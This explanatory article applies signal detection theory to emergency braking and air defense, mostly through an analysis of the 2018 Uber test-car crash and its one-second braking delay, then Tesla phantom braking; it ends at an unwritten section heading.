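# Detection thresholds and suppressed actions in automated driving and air defense

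## False alarms, misses and the choice of a threshold

A detection threshold is the amount of evidence a system requires before it treats something as a hazard or threat. Any machine that acts on uncertain evidence has one. A car with automatic emergency braking (AEB) monitors the road ahead with cameras or radar and, once the evidence of an obstacle is strong enough, brakes by itself to avoid a collision or make it less severe. An air-defense system such as the American Patriot, which shoots down aircraft and missiles, applies a similar test to the objects on its radar before it fires or advises its crew to fire.

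If the threshold is too low, the car brakes hard on an empty road and the missile battery fires at a friendly or civilian aircraft. If it is too high, the car hits things it could have avoided and attackers get through. No setting removes both kinds of error as long as harmless things sometimes produce the same sensor readings as dangerous ones. Signal detection theory applies to this choice in both systems, but the numbers that go into it are very different for each.

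### Signal detection theory

Signal detection theory began with radar. Operators in the Second World War watched a line sweep around a circular screen and had to judge whether a brief spot of light behind it was an aircraft or noise. Hanover College's *Signal Detection Theory* still teaches the subject with this example. *The theory of signal detectability* (Peterson, Birdsall and Fox, 1954) describes the problem more generally. An observer receives a voltage that varies over a set period and must decide whether it comes from noise alone or from a signal plus noise. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation Practices* (2025) recounts how psychologists soon adopted the radar engineers' methods through the work of Tanner and Swets.

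Such a decision can end in four ways. A hit is a response to a real hazard, and a miss is a failure to respond to one. A false alarm is a response when there is no hazard. In a correct rejection, there is no hazard and the system does not respond. On an ordinary drive, nearly all of a car's decisions are correct rejections.

Two rates describe a detector's performance. The hit rate is the share of real hazards it responds to, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases it responds to. A false-alarm rate of 0.1% means that the detector responds to one harmless case in a thousand, not that one alarm in a thousand is false. The share of alarms that are false also depends on how many real hazards there are.

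Counting false alarms takes some judgment. Lees and Lee, in *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response*, distinguish a false alarm, which corresponds to no threat and makes no sense to the driver, from an unnecessary alarm, which occurs when the algorithm rates a situation as hazardous but the driver does not. A driver who complains that the car braked for nothing may have experienced either one.

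False alarms and misses occur because harmless and dangerous cases can produce the same evidence. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) illustrates this with glaucoma, an eye disease that usually occurs with high pressure in the eye. In its hypothetical figures, normal eyes have pressures from 0 to 40 and diseased eyes from 10 to 50. A reading of 45 can only come from a diseased eye, but a reading of 25 may come from either. A physician who treats everyone at 30 or above will miss some disease and raise some false alarms. Lowering the cutoff to 20 detects more disease but also raises more false alarms. The same problem arises when the evidence is the strength of a radar echo or a neural network's score for "pedestrian".

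The ROC curve (short for "receiver operating characteristic", a term from radio receivers) shows the pairs of hit rate and false-alarm rate that a detector can reach as its threshold changes. On a graph with the false-alarm rate on the horizontal axis and the hit rate on the vertical axis, the curve runs from the lower left, where the detector responds to nothing, to the upper right, where it responds to everything. A detector that guesses at random stays on the diagonal between those corners. The better the detector, the more its curve bows toward the upper left, where it would catch every hazard and never raise a false alarm.

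### The decision rule

The curve lays out the available choices without picking one. To pick, a designer needs to know how common real hazards are and how bad each error is. The rule is then:

> Act when L > [C(false alarm) × (1 − p)] / [C(miss) × p]

L, the likelihood ratio, is the probability of the evidence if the hazard is real divided by its probability if the hazard is not real. In the glaucoma figures, a pressure of 30 is about twice as common among diseased eyes as among normal ones, so L is about 2; at a pressure of 20, L is about one half. The base rate, p, is the share of cases the system examines that are real hazards, and 1 − p is the share that are harmless. C(false alarm) and C(miss) are the costs of the two errors, in any common unit, and correct decisions have a cost of zero.

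The rule follows from the odds that an object is a hazard, which are p to 1 − p before the system looks at the evidence. The evidence multiplies those odds by L. Acting risks a false alarm if the object is harmless, and holding back risks a miss if it is a hazard, so acting has the lower expected cost when L × p × C(miss) is greater than (1 − p) × C(false alarm). Dividing both sides by p × C(miss) gives the rule.

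The numbers in these examples are invented. If one object in 100,000 on the road is a real emergency and a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the car should brake when L exceeds about 100. The car still needs strong evidence because emergencies are so rare. If one radar track in ten is hostile and the two errors are equally bad, the battery should fire when L exceeds 9. If shooting down an airliner is instead ten times as bad as letting one attacker through, the threshold rises to 90.

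Swets and colleagues credit the rule to Peterson, Birdsall and Fox, and give a fuller form that also counts the benefits of correct decisions. Setting those benefits to zero, as here, simplifies the arithmetic but loses some realism, because correct decisions also have consequences. For example, a car that rightly brakes hard for a child may still be struck from behind.

The rule also works in reverse. Given a threshold and a base rate, it yields the ratio of costs that would justify them, even if nobody ever wrote that ratio down. Swets and colleagues argue to professionals reluctant to quantify costs and benefits that any threshold implies some weighing of them, and that an explicit weighing can at least be criticized. They also report a case from the 1970s in which the US Air Force had no control over the thresholds its technicians used. It carried 149 metal specimens around 17 bases and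 had technicians inspect them for cracks, 121 of them with ultrasound. Each technician applied a personal threshold, and their false-alarm rates ranged from zero to almost 100%.

### Why rare hazards produce mostly false alarms

The base rate is the hardest quantity in the rule to judge intuitively. Suppose a detector has a 99% hit rate and a 0.1% false-alarm rate, which sounds excellent, and is used in two settings. On the road, it examines 100,000 objects, one of which is a real emergency. In the air, it examines 1,000 tracks, 100 of which are hostile.

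| | Road: 1 real hazard in 100,000 | Air: 100 real hazards in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected hits | 0.99 | 99 |
| Expected misses | 0.01 | 1 |
| Expected false alarms | about 100 | about 0.9 |
| Share of alarms that are true | about 1% | about 99% |

The detector is the same in both columns, but it raises about 100 false alarms for each true one on the road and about one for every 99 true ones in the air. By the decision rule, braking at every alarm on the road makes sense only if a miss is more than about 100 times as bad as a false alarm. That may well be true where a false alarm only jolts the passengers and a miss kills someone. It is much less obvious on a fast road with a truck close behind, where sudden braking could cause a crash.

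*Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* (Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba, 1997) made this argument about cars when collision warnings were new. Sensors had become cheap and reliable, and engineers had developed warning systems with high hit rates and low false-alarm rates. But collisions are so rare that only a small proportion of alarms from such a system may be true. The argument is analytical and doesn't depend on the faults of 1990s hardware. Better sensors reduce the problem, but a detector for very rare events needs an extremely low false-alarm rate for most of its alarms to be true.

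Aviation had the same problem early. Swets and colleagues cite an estimate that a detector of plastic explosives in luggage, with a 95% hit rate and a 5% false-alarm rate, would have produced five million false alarms for every bomb it found. Those figures imply roughly one bomb in 95 million bags. Cockpit warnings of other aircraft, the ground and wind shear gave so many false alarms that officials asked whether one true alarm in 20 was enough to keep pilots responding quickly. Buyers of these systems commonly specified a high hit rate without mentioning false alarms, and manufacturers were willing to comply.

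A threshold that suits one setting can also be badly wrong in another. Swets and colleagues give the example of HIV blood tests. Manufacturers chose cutoffs for screening donated blood, and the cutoffs stayed the same when clinics began using the tests for diagnosis, in groups where the estimated number infected ranged from 30 to 45,000 per 100,000. If the costs of error stayed the same across these groups, the best cutoff, expressed as a likelihood ratio, would range from about 3,000 down to nearly 1. Kaivanto and Steel (2019), who apply signal detection theory to a philosophical debate about values in science, conclude more generally that nobody can set such a threshold without base-rate information.

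For air defense, this means that the favorable column of the table applies only while attackers are common. If the same battery is under a busy civil air route, where one track in 10,000 is hostile, the same detector gives about ten false alarms for each true one.

### Moving the threshold and improving the detector

There are two ways to reduce false alarms, and public argument about automated systems often confuses them. One is to raise the threshold, which moves the system along its existing ROC curve and causes more misses. Swets and colleagues give illustrative figures for breast-cancer screening. If radiologists call a woman back when the estimated probability of cancer is above 5%, they find 80 of every 100 cancers and call back 20 of every 100 healthy women. With a cutoff of 2% and mammograms of the same quality, they find 95 cancers and call back 50 healthy women.

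The alternative is to get better evidence, so that hazards and harmless things overlap less. This raises the whole curve. In one experiment that Swets and colleagues describe, general radiologists rated each mammogram on a checklist of features and received a probability of cancer computed from those ratings. At a false-alarm rate of 20%, their hit rate rose from 67% to 80%. They could instead have kept the hit rate at 67% and cut the false-alarm rate from 20% to 8%, or improved both rates by less. In a car, better cameras, a second kind of sensor with different weaknesses, and better tracking (linking successive detections to one moving object) also reduce the overlap.

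An improvement in one error rate therefore doesn't show that a detector is better. If a carmaker announces that needless braking has fallen by half, the detector may be better, or the company may have raised the threshold and accepted more collisions. Telling which happened requires both the false alarm rate and the miss rate, measured on the same kind of traffic. Even with a better detector, somebody still has to decide whether to use the improvement to reduce misses or false alarms.

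### Where a threshold can sit

Real systems spread the threshold, which we have so far treated as one number, over several stages. Four of these stages appear in both cars and air defense: the sensor filter, classification, the waiting time for confirmation, and permission to act.

A radar picks up noise all the time, so it first discards returns that are too weak to distinguish from that noise. Fehlner, in an article on radar performance, traces the mathematics of this filter to two papers by J. I. Marcum from 1947 and 1948, which expressed the probability of detection as a function of the signal-to-noise ratio. Designers at this stage rarely put a number on how bad a false alarm or a miss would be. They can instead fix the false-alarm rate they will tolerate and take the highest hit rate available at that level. A filter may also discard returns by kind, such as everything that moves too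 slowly to be an aircraft. Later stages never receive the returns that a filter discards.

Classification assigns each remaining object a type, such as pedestrian, plastic bag, airliner or missile. Patriot's classification criteria are measured features such as speed, descent angle and the lack of a friendly reply to identification friend or foe (IFF), a radio challenge that a friendly aircraft's transponder answers automatically. A correct reply is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but silence is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, because the transponder may be broken or switched off. Deciding how much weight to give silence is itself a choice of threshold.

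A system can also look again before it acts. If the detector in the table must raise two alarms in a row, and its errors on the two looks are independent, the false-alarm rate drops from one in a thousand to one in a million, while the hit rate falls only from 99% to 98%. In practice the gain is smaller because errors tend to repeat, since a shadow that resembled an obstacle a tenth of a second ago still resembles one now. In the statistician Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, the system acts when the accumulated likelihood ratio passes an upper limit, dismisses the object when the ratio falls below a lower limit, and otherwise keeps looking. *Theory of signal detectability*, a later paper on adaptive receivers, shows that the optimum detector of Peterson, Birdsall and Fox can also work sequentially.

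Wald's test puts no penalty on elapsed time, but a car at 100 kilometers an hour covers about 28 meters every second. Jones's *Approaches to Enhance Driver Situational Assessment Aids* describes the trade-off this creates for collision warnings. An early alert gives the driver a better chance of avoiding the hazard but is more likely to be unnecessary, because the sensor was wrong or the danger would have passed. Uber's test car in Tempe, Arizona, had a waiting period of this sort in 2018. After detecting an emergency, its software withheld braking for one second, which was called "action suppression."

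Permission to act is the last stage. A car's software may detect an obstacle with high confidence and still be allowed only to sound a warning or brake at partial force. In armed forces, permission is set by orders. Rules of engagement state when and against what a force may fire. Within those rules, a commander gives air-defense crews a weapons control status, which sets how certain they must be before firing. Under "weapons free" they may fire at anything they have not positively identified as friendly. Under "weapons tight" they may fire only at what they have positively identified as hostile, and under "weapons hold" only in self-defense or on a direct order. A change from free to tight means that crews may no longer fire at an aircraft just because they have not identified it as friendly. A commander can order this change by radio in a few seconds, without changing the radar or the software.

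Losses compound across the stages. If each of the four passes 95% of real threats, and each errs independently of the others, only about 81% of threats lead to a response. Four teams that each accept a 5% loss at their own stage can therefore build a system that misses nearly one threat in five. A lenient order at the last stage cannot make up for a strict filter at the first, because a crew under "weapons free" will not fire at a missile that its radar has already discarded as noise.

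## How Uber's test car withheld emergency braking

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a 2017 Volvo XC90, was being driven by an automated system that Uber had developed and installed. The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, so the sensor filter had not discarded her. The failures came later, in classification, the wait for confirmation, and permission to brake.

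The most complete account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates transport accidents but does not assign legal fault. The agency's preliminary report of May 2018, summarized in Urbanism Next's *Preliminary Report Highway HWY18MH010*, put the first detection at about 6 seconds before impact and the recognition of an emergency at 1.3 seconds. The final report revised these figures to 5.6 and 1.2 seconds.

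Press accounts also disagree about whether the car warned its operator, the Uber employee in the driver's seat. The Los Angeles Times (2018) reported from the preliminary findings that the system was not designed to alert her. Mark Harris, in IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, wrote that it alerted her while it withheld braking. The NTSB eventually established that the car gave no alert when it began to withhold braking, but sounded one a second later, 0.2 seconds before impact.

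### From first detection to impact

The road was dry and lit, with a speed limit of 45 mph (72 km/h), and the car was traveling at about that speed in the right-hand lane. Herzberg was crossing from the median, on the car's left, toward the right-hand curb, at a place with no crosswalk. The car scanned the road with radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. The system reported no sensor failures during the trip.

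The software labeled each object it detected as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other" and predicted its path. It based the prediction on the object's tracking history (its previously detected locations) and a typical goal for that label. For example, it assigned a vehicle in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along the lane. It assigned no goal to an object labeled "other" and treated it as stationary.

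NTSB investigators built this timeline from data that Uber supplied:

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label given to Herzberg | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (from radar) | None; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (from lidar, as are all later labels) | Standing still; not in the car's path |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Standing still; not in the car's path |
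| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and the next lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Standing still; not in the car's path |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the next lane to the left |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path: emergency, braking withheld |
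| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path: alert, gradual slowdown planned |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | | Operator takes the steering wheel |

Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the tracking history and treated Herzberg as a new object. Without earlier positions it could not tell that she was moving across the road. When a label lasted long enough for some history to build up, the goal that went with it pointed the prediction along the lane, because vehicles and bicycles usually travel that way. Neither prediction put her in front of the car, so the car had no reason to brake. (It slowed a little from 44.7 mph because it was due to turn right at the next intersection.)

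At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software detected an unknown object partly in the car's lane, classified it as motionless, and planned to steer around it on the right. Herzberg was walking toward that side, and 0.3 seconds later the plan no longer worked.

Uber's software observed Herzberg many times, but it discarded its earlier evidence about her movement each time it reclassified her. The evidence therefore didn't accumulate as it does in Wald's sequential test, and more than four seconds of observation didn't help much.

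After the first moment, the car's changing labels for the pedestrian all came from lidar, so the disagreement was mostly between one sensor's successive readings. The car was not waiting to settle on a label before braking. It made a prediction at each step, but the predictions were wrong. These facts are a reason to doubt a common reading of the crash. *Fast or Accurate?* (2022), a paper on the conflict between speed and accuracy in automated vehicles, treats the crash as a badly handled trade-off between the two, in which the car's sensors disagreed about whether a pedestrian was ahead and the car did not resolve the disagreement in time to brake.

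The software never labeled her a "pedestrian." IEEE Spectrum reported that it could apply that label only near a crosswalk, and the NTSB says nearly the same in one passage. Elsewhere the agency writes that the software could identify pedestrians but did not assign the goal of crossing to those away from crosswalks. It could still have predicted a crossing from a pedestrian's observed speed, as long as the label stayed the same. Either way, the designers had not accounted for jaywalkers, even though Uber trained its operators to expect them and operators told investigators that they routinely met them during tests.

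### The emergency rule

Uber defined an emergency by how hard the car would have to brake to avoid a collision. It set a limit on deceleration of 7 m/s², or 0.71 times the acceleration of gravity. This is hard braking, but Tempe police determined that the car could average 0.92 times gravity on that stretch of road. Uber also set a limit of 5 m/s³ on jerk, the rate at which deceleration changes. At that rate, the car needs 1.4 seconds to go from no braking to 7 m/s².

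The rule worked as follows:

1. If avoiding a collision required more than 7 m/s² of deceleration or more than 5 m/s³ of jerk, the software declared an emergency and began the one second of action suppression. The operator received no alert when it began.
2. During that second the software checked the hazard and calculated another path, and the operator could take over.
3. If the hazard was still there after the second, and the car could now avoid it within both limits, the car braked as hard as the limits allowed.
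4. If the car could not avoid the collision within the limits, it sounded an alert and began to slow down gradually. It did not brake at the maximum just to make the impact less severe.

In Tempe, the car reached step 4 0.2 seconds before impact. Because of a slight communication delay, the NTSB could not tell whether the gradual slowdown started before the operator took the wheel.

Step 3 offered little protection against a stationary hazard. If avoiding an obstacle takes braking of more than 7 m/s² now, it will take even harder braking when the car is a second closer. The car would therefore brake hard only if the obstacle had partly cleared the road during that second or the software had revised its estimate. If a real hazard persisted, the operator had to do any hard braking herself, and in this case she was looking down at her phone. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical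 document from the same investigation, calls the operator "the primary countermeasure" in such situations.

Uber told investigators that it had introduced action suppression because it was concerned about false alarms. The system was still in development and might detect a nonexistent hazard, then make the car perform an unnecessary extreme maneuver.

This concern is understandable given that Uber's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. If the software had declared a false emergency on one trip in a hundred (an invented rate), immediate braking would have led to 500 needless hard stops on that route alone. Such stops can cause collisions. Uber's records list 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving its cars in autonomous mode between September 2016 and March 2018. In 25 of them, another vehicle rear-ended the test car, but the NTSB doesn't report how many of those followed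 sudden braking.

Action suppression was a crude way to reduce false alarms, however, because it held back hard braking whether the software had one faint detection or a hundred clear ones. Commenters debated this under *Early leaks and reports on Uber weren't too long on the truth*, a post on the blog of Brad Templeton, who writes about self-driving cars. One objected that the rule did not identify false alarms, since it delayed the response to real obstacles just as much. Another replied that a brief delay is a reasonable way to gather more data about something unexpected, and suggested 100 to 300 milliseconds instead of a full second. The second commenter is right that looking again can separate real hazards from false ones, but only if the software combines the new readings with old ones. Uber's software discarded the old ones each time it changed an object's label.

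### Volvo's emergency braking

The Volvo also came with its own forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking, called City Safety. Both could detect pedestrians and bicyclists. They switched off automatically whenever Uber's system was driving, which Volvo had made possible.

The two companies gave technical reasons for this. Uber's radars worked on the same frequencies as Volvo's, so each system was likely to misread the other's signals. Volvo also had not designed the brake module to select between braking commands if both systems sent one. Neither reason involved false alarms in Uber's software.

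Accounts of the crash often confuse Uber's decision to disable Volvo's emergency braking with its decision to restrain its own. Fortune (2018) reported that Uber's software had recognized the need for emergency braking but that Uber had disabled Volvo's system, and it used Uber's reason for restraining its own system to explain why Volvo's was disabled. *Criminal Liability in AI-Enabled Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) states that Uber had disabled the emergency braking of its self-driving system to minimize clashes with human intervention. In fact, Uber's system could still brake at up to 7 m/s² when that was enough to avoid a collision, but it would not brake hard immediately in an emergency, or brake hard at all when the collision was unavoidable.

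The two decisions had different remedies. With action suppression, Uber accepted more misses in exchange for fewer false alarms. It switched off City Safety, a second detector, because two pieces of equipment were incompatible, and engineers could fix that without increasing either kind of error. After the crash, Uber moved its radars to another frequency and worked out with Volvo when each system's braking command would have priority. By December 2018 the two systems were running together.

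To test whether City Safety would have saved Herzberg, Volvo simulated 20 variations of her walking speed and crossing angle. Assuming the driver did nothing, the car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. It usually avoided her without stopping, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear. The warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact, and braking would have begun 1.4 seconds before.

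These results are probably somewhat optimistic. Volvo was testing its own product, and the model assumed ideal sensors and a pedestrian who walked in a straight line at a constant speed. City Safety's stated range for avoiding or softening collisions with pedestrians also ended at 43 mph, and the car was going between 43 and 44 mph when Volvo's braking would have begun. The NTSB also says the system could slow the car by at most 28 mph for a pedestrian. That is hard to reconcile with an impact below 10 mph, and the NTSB does not explain the difference.

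Other tests gave similar but less precise results. Thatcham Research, a British organization, recreated the crash on a closed course with the same car model, the same speed and a moving dummy pushing a bicycle. The Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before striking it. Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, had found that a 2017 Volvo S90 with the same generation of equipment avoided an adult crossing the road at speeds up to 37 mph. The NTSB concluded that City Safety might have prevented the crash or made it less severe. The tests show that Volvo's detector would probably have responded in this case, but they did not measure false alarms, so they cannot show that it was better than Uber's overall.

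### Braking arithmetic

The recorded speeds also make it possible to estimate what Uber's own system could have done if it had braked as soon as it recognized the emergency. The estimates below are arithmetic, not NTSB findings.

At 1.2 seconds before impact the car was traveling at 43.2 mph, or 19.3 meters per second. Adding up the distance at the recorded speeds puts it about 22 meters from the point of impact. Suppose that it began to brake at that moment from zero deceleration. While the braking builds up at a constant jerk *j*, the speed after *t* seconds is

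> v = 19.3 − ½ *j* *t*²

Once deceleration reaches 7 m/s², it stays there.

With the old jerk limit of 5 m/s³, the car covers the 22 meters in slightly over 1.2 seconds, before its braking reaches full strength. It slows by about 3.8 meters per second and strikes Herzberg at about 35 mph. With the limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted after the crash, braking reaches its full 7 m/s² in 0.35 seconds, after the car has covered 6.6 meters. Braking over the remaining distance slows it to about 23 mph.

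| Braking | Speed at the point of impact |
|---|---|
| As recorded | 39 mph |
| At once, jerk limit 5 m/s³ | about 35 mph |
| At once, jerk limit 20 m/s³ | about 23 mph |
| After a check of 0.3 seconds, jerk limit 20 m/s³ | about 30 mph |

Impact energy is proportional to the square of the speed, so an impact at 23 mph has a little over a third of the energy of one at 39 mph, and an impact at 35 mph has about four-fifths.

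The calculation ignores the mild braking already under way for the turn. Including that braking, at roughly the rate the recorded speeds imply, lowers the 35 mph estimate to about 31 mph and the 23 mph estimate to about 22 mph. The calculation also ignores any delay in the brakes, which would raise all the estimates. Under any of these assumptions, the car would still have struck Herzberg if she was in the same place when it arrived. In the 23 mph case, it would have arrived about a quarter of a second later than it did, too little time for her to walk far.

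The last row of the table shows how the shorter delay proposed on Templeton's blog would have affected the impact speed. With the newer jerk limit, each tenth of a second spent checking adds roughly 2 mph. A designer might accept that increase if the check removed most false alarms. A one-second delay used up nearly all the time available, and braking afterward would have reduced the impact speed by less than 1 mph even with the newer limit.

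### Which design choice mattered most

The loss of the tracking history did the most harm because it created the emergency. At its speed that night, the car could have stopped in about 42 meters within the old limits on deceleration and jerk (again, this is a calculated figure). It was that far away about 2.2 seconds before impact. If the software had predicted Herzberg's path correctly at any earlier moment, the car could have stopped within those limits, and action suppression would never have started. At 2.5 seconds before impact, the software still classified her as a bicycle traveling along the next lane.

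One of the commenters on Templeton's post reached a similar conclusion by reasoning through the sequence: the missing trajectory caused the crash, and the restraint on emergency braking made it worse. The arithmetic supports this and adds a complication. The settings that governed emergencies protected each other from correction, so that changing any one of them alone would have made almost no difference:

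- Without action suppression, the software would still have judged the collision unavoidable at 1.2 seconds. It would have sounded the alert a second earlier and started a gradual slowdown.
- If Uber had allowed hard braking to soften an unavoidable impact but kept the one-second delay, the car would have had 0.2 seconds to brake.
- If Uber had only raised the jerk limit, the car would still have needed about 30 meters to stop and had 22, so the software would have declared an emergency and withheld braking as before.

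Uber would have had to change all three precautions to reduce the impact speed to 23 mph. A team reviewing them separately could reasonably have concluded that none mattered much, even though such precautions can together leave a car that hardly brakes.

Uber's design had a high threshold for hard braking but no lower threshold for slowing gently. From 3.8 seconds before impact, the software's label for Herzberg switched back and forth between vehicle and other. By then the software had detected something in the next lane but could not classify it consistently. If the car had slowed at 2 m/s² from that point, it would have reached her crossing point at about 24 mph, nearly a second later than it did. At a normal walking pace, she would have been more than a meter farther on. A needless gentle slowdown annoys people far less than a needless emergency stop, so by the decision rule it should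 require much less evidence.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash, and Uber's inadequate risk assessment and supervision of operators as contributing factors. Visual Expert, a website on human factors, criticizes the agency for leaving the driving system out of this statement. It describes the one-second delay as "a feature, not a bug," since Uber had designed it to reduce false alarms. The criticism is fair as applied to the statement but less fair to the investigation as a whole, since three of the agency's formal findings deal directly with the software's design.

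One of those findings is that Uber did not adequately manage its software's known limits, including the software's inability to classify Herzberg and predict her path. A second is that withholding hard braking when a crash was unavoidable made testing on public roads riskier. The third is that switching off City Safety without fully replacing its capabilities removed a layer of protection.

The NTSB was more lenient about action suppression itself. It wrote that briefly withholding a planned maneuver "may be reasonable from a technical perspective" because errors such as false alarms are to be expected in a system under development. It objected to combining the delay with a design that did not brake to mitigate a crash and with the lack of other safeguards. Uber had also cut the crew from two operators to one about five months before the crash. On this view, a filter against false alarms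 is acceptable as long as another safeguard responds to the real hazards it filters out.

The concession is sound for a short delay, but the agency never examined whether one second was the right length. It didn't calculate how much more the car would have slowed without the delay, or how many false alarms the delay prevented. Uber may have had figures on false alarms, but the final report includes none, so nobody outside the company can tell whether a delay of a tenth of a second would have worked nearly as well.

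### Removing action suppression

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018 with different software. Uber had removed action suppression gradually, first shortening the delay to less than a second and testing the effect. The new system braked hard in an emergency even if braking could only make the impact less severe, and the jerk limit rose from 5 to 20 m/s³. The software kept an object's tracking history when its label changed, and it allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

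Uber ran its sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version of this software. It reported that the software labeled Herzberg a pedestrian at about 88 meters, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and began to brake more than 4 seconds before it, early enough to avoid the crash. This supports the view that tracking mattered most, because braking that early doesn't need to be hard. But Uber ran the test itself, on a crash its engineers had already studied closely, and one success is weak evidence of how often the software would detect other pedestrians.

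Uber also told investigators that removing the delay had not increased false alarms. Even if that is true, it doesn't show that the company never had to choose between false alarms and misses, or that the delay had always been pointless.

Most importantly, the new tests had a top speed of 25 mph, down from 45. At 25 mph a car can stop in about 16 meters even under the old limits on deceleration and jerk. An object that suddenly appears 22 meters ahead, as Herzberg in effect did, is an emergency at 43 mph, but at 25 mph ordinary braking is enough. Most of the false detections that would have triggered action suppression in Tempe would therefore not have counted as emergencies in the new tests. The higher jerk limit probably further reduced the number that did, since it let the car avoid more obstacles without exceeding its limits.

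The comparison also combines the effects of several changes. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* attributes to Uber the narrower statement that false alarms had not increased after the company removed the delay "coupled with other technical and operational changes." Better tracking could have reduced false alarms enough to hide an increase caused by removing the delay. The tests ran on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, and the NTSB gives neither the distance driven nor the number of false alarms before or after. On a route that short, a system could easily run for months without encountering the conditions that used to cause false alarms.

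Uber's statement does suggest that the company found a combination of speed, tracking and braking rules that worked without the delay, at least on one quiet loop. Some of the improvement may have come from a better detector. The rest came from driving more slowly, which Uber could have done in March 2018 without better software. To find out whether the delay had been necessary at 45 mph, Uber would have had to run the old software at that speed, preferably on a closed course, and count the needless hard stops with and without the delay. The NTSB's published documents contain no such comparison.

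## Phantom braking and missed obstacles in driver-assistance systems

Uber's test fleet was small, and the company never published how often its cars braked unnecessarily. Driver-assistance systems, by contrast, run in millions of privately owned cars. Owners complain to the government when a car brakes without cause, and a federal order requires carmakers to report serious crashes in which such a system was in use. These complaints and reports provide a public record of both phantom braking and missed obstacles, but they are a poor basis for estimating how often either happens.

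Driver-assistance systems control a car's speed, and often its steering, while the driver remains responsible for watching the road. Adaptive cruise control holds a speed the driver has chosen and slows the car behind slower traffic. Automatic emergency braking (AEB) is separate and brakes only when a collision is close. Either can produce phantom braking, which is sudden braking with nothing in the road to justify it.

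### False obstacles in radar and camera data

Car radar measures distance and closing speed well but usually judges height poorly. A moving car closes on an overhead sign at the same speed as on a car stopped in the lane, so radar that cannot tell that the sign is above the road may mistake it for an obstacle. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) lists overpasses and bridge abutments as sources of such false detections. It also says that manufacturers may delay or withhold emergency braking for a stationary vehicle that only the radar has detected.

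A designer can avoid most of these false alarms by having the system ignore anything it has never detected moving, because nearly all stationary objects along a highway are harmless. Suppose, for illustration, that a car passes 10,000 signs, bridges and barriers for each vehicle stopped in its lane. If its detector mistakes one in a thousand of them for an obstacle, the car will brake falsely ten times for each stopped vehicle it meets. Ignoring every stationary object prevents those ten false alarms, but the car will then also drive into the stopped vehicle unless the driver or another system reacts. Ignoring only weak returns misses fewer real obstacles, since many weak returns are noise, but a motorcycle or a distant car can also return a weak signal.

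Cameras make different mistakes because they record only brightness and color, and software has to infer distance and speed from the image. A dark shadow across the lane can look like a solid object. In The Washington Post's *Tesla drivers report a surge in 'phantom braking'* (2022), Tesla owners often mentioned oncoming trucks on two-lane roads. One wrote that the car dropped from 50 mph to a near-stop on a straight road around noon, apparently because of a large truck. Two vehicles approaching each other at 55 mph each close a gap of 100 meters in about two seconds, so if the software places the truck slightly too close to the car's lane, a collision seems imminent.

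In another case from the same article, a Tesla in San Francisco slowed from 25 to 15 mph for a plastic bag. The bag was really there, so in Lees and Lee's terms this was an unnecessary alarm rather than a false one. A better camera would have helped only if the software could also recognize that the bag was harmless.

High speed makes the problem worse for either sensor. To stop at a gentle 3 m/s², a car at 45 mph must begin braking about 67 meters before an obstacle, and a car at 70 mph about 163 meters before it. At the longer distance, the system must decide whether to brake while the obstacle covers a much smaller part of the camera image and its lane is harder to determine by radar. If the system waits for better evidence, it will have to brake harder.

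Two sensors can check each other, but the designer must decide what the car does when they disagree. In this invented example, each sensor has a hit rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, and their errors are independent:

| Rule | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor alone | 95% | 1% |
| Brake only if both detect an obstacle | about 90% | 0.01% |
| Brake if either detects an obstacle | about 99.8% | about 2% |

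Phil Koopman, who studies the safety of autonomous vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, told The Washington Post that phantom braking happens when developers set the decision threshold badly. He also said that other companies cross-check several types of sensor, which is harder with only one type. If Tesla had raised the threshold on its cameras, its cars would have missed more obstacles, while a second type of sensor could have reduced both phantom braking and missed obstacles. But a car that brakes only when both sensors agree will miss some obstacles that one of them detected.

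In May 2021, Tesla stopped fitting radar to the Model 3 and Model Y cars it built in North America and relied on cameras instead. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* reports that Tesla also turned off the radar in older cars, and quotes the reason its chief executive, Elon Musk, gave at the time: "Vision became so good that radar actually reduced SNR" (the signal-to-noise ratio). In signal detection theory, more evidence cannot make an ideal detector worse, because the detector can ignore evidence that doesn't help. But real software can combine two sensors badly, and a radar that repeatedly registers bridges as obstacles may do more harm than good. Musk's claim may therefore have been true of Tesla's radar and software in 2021 without being true of radar in general.

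### The faulty update of October 2021

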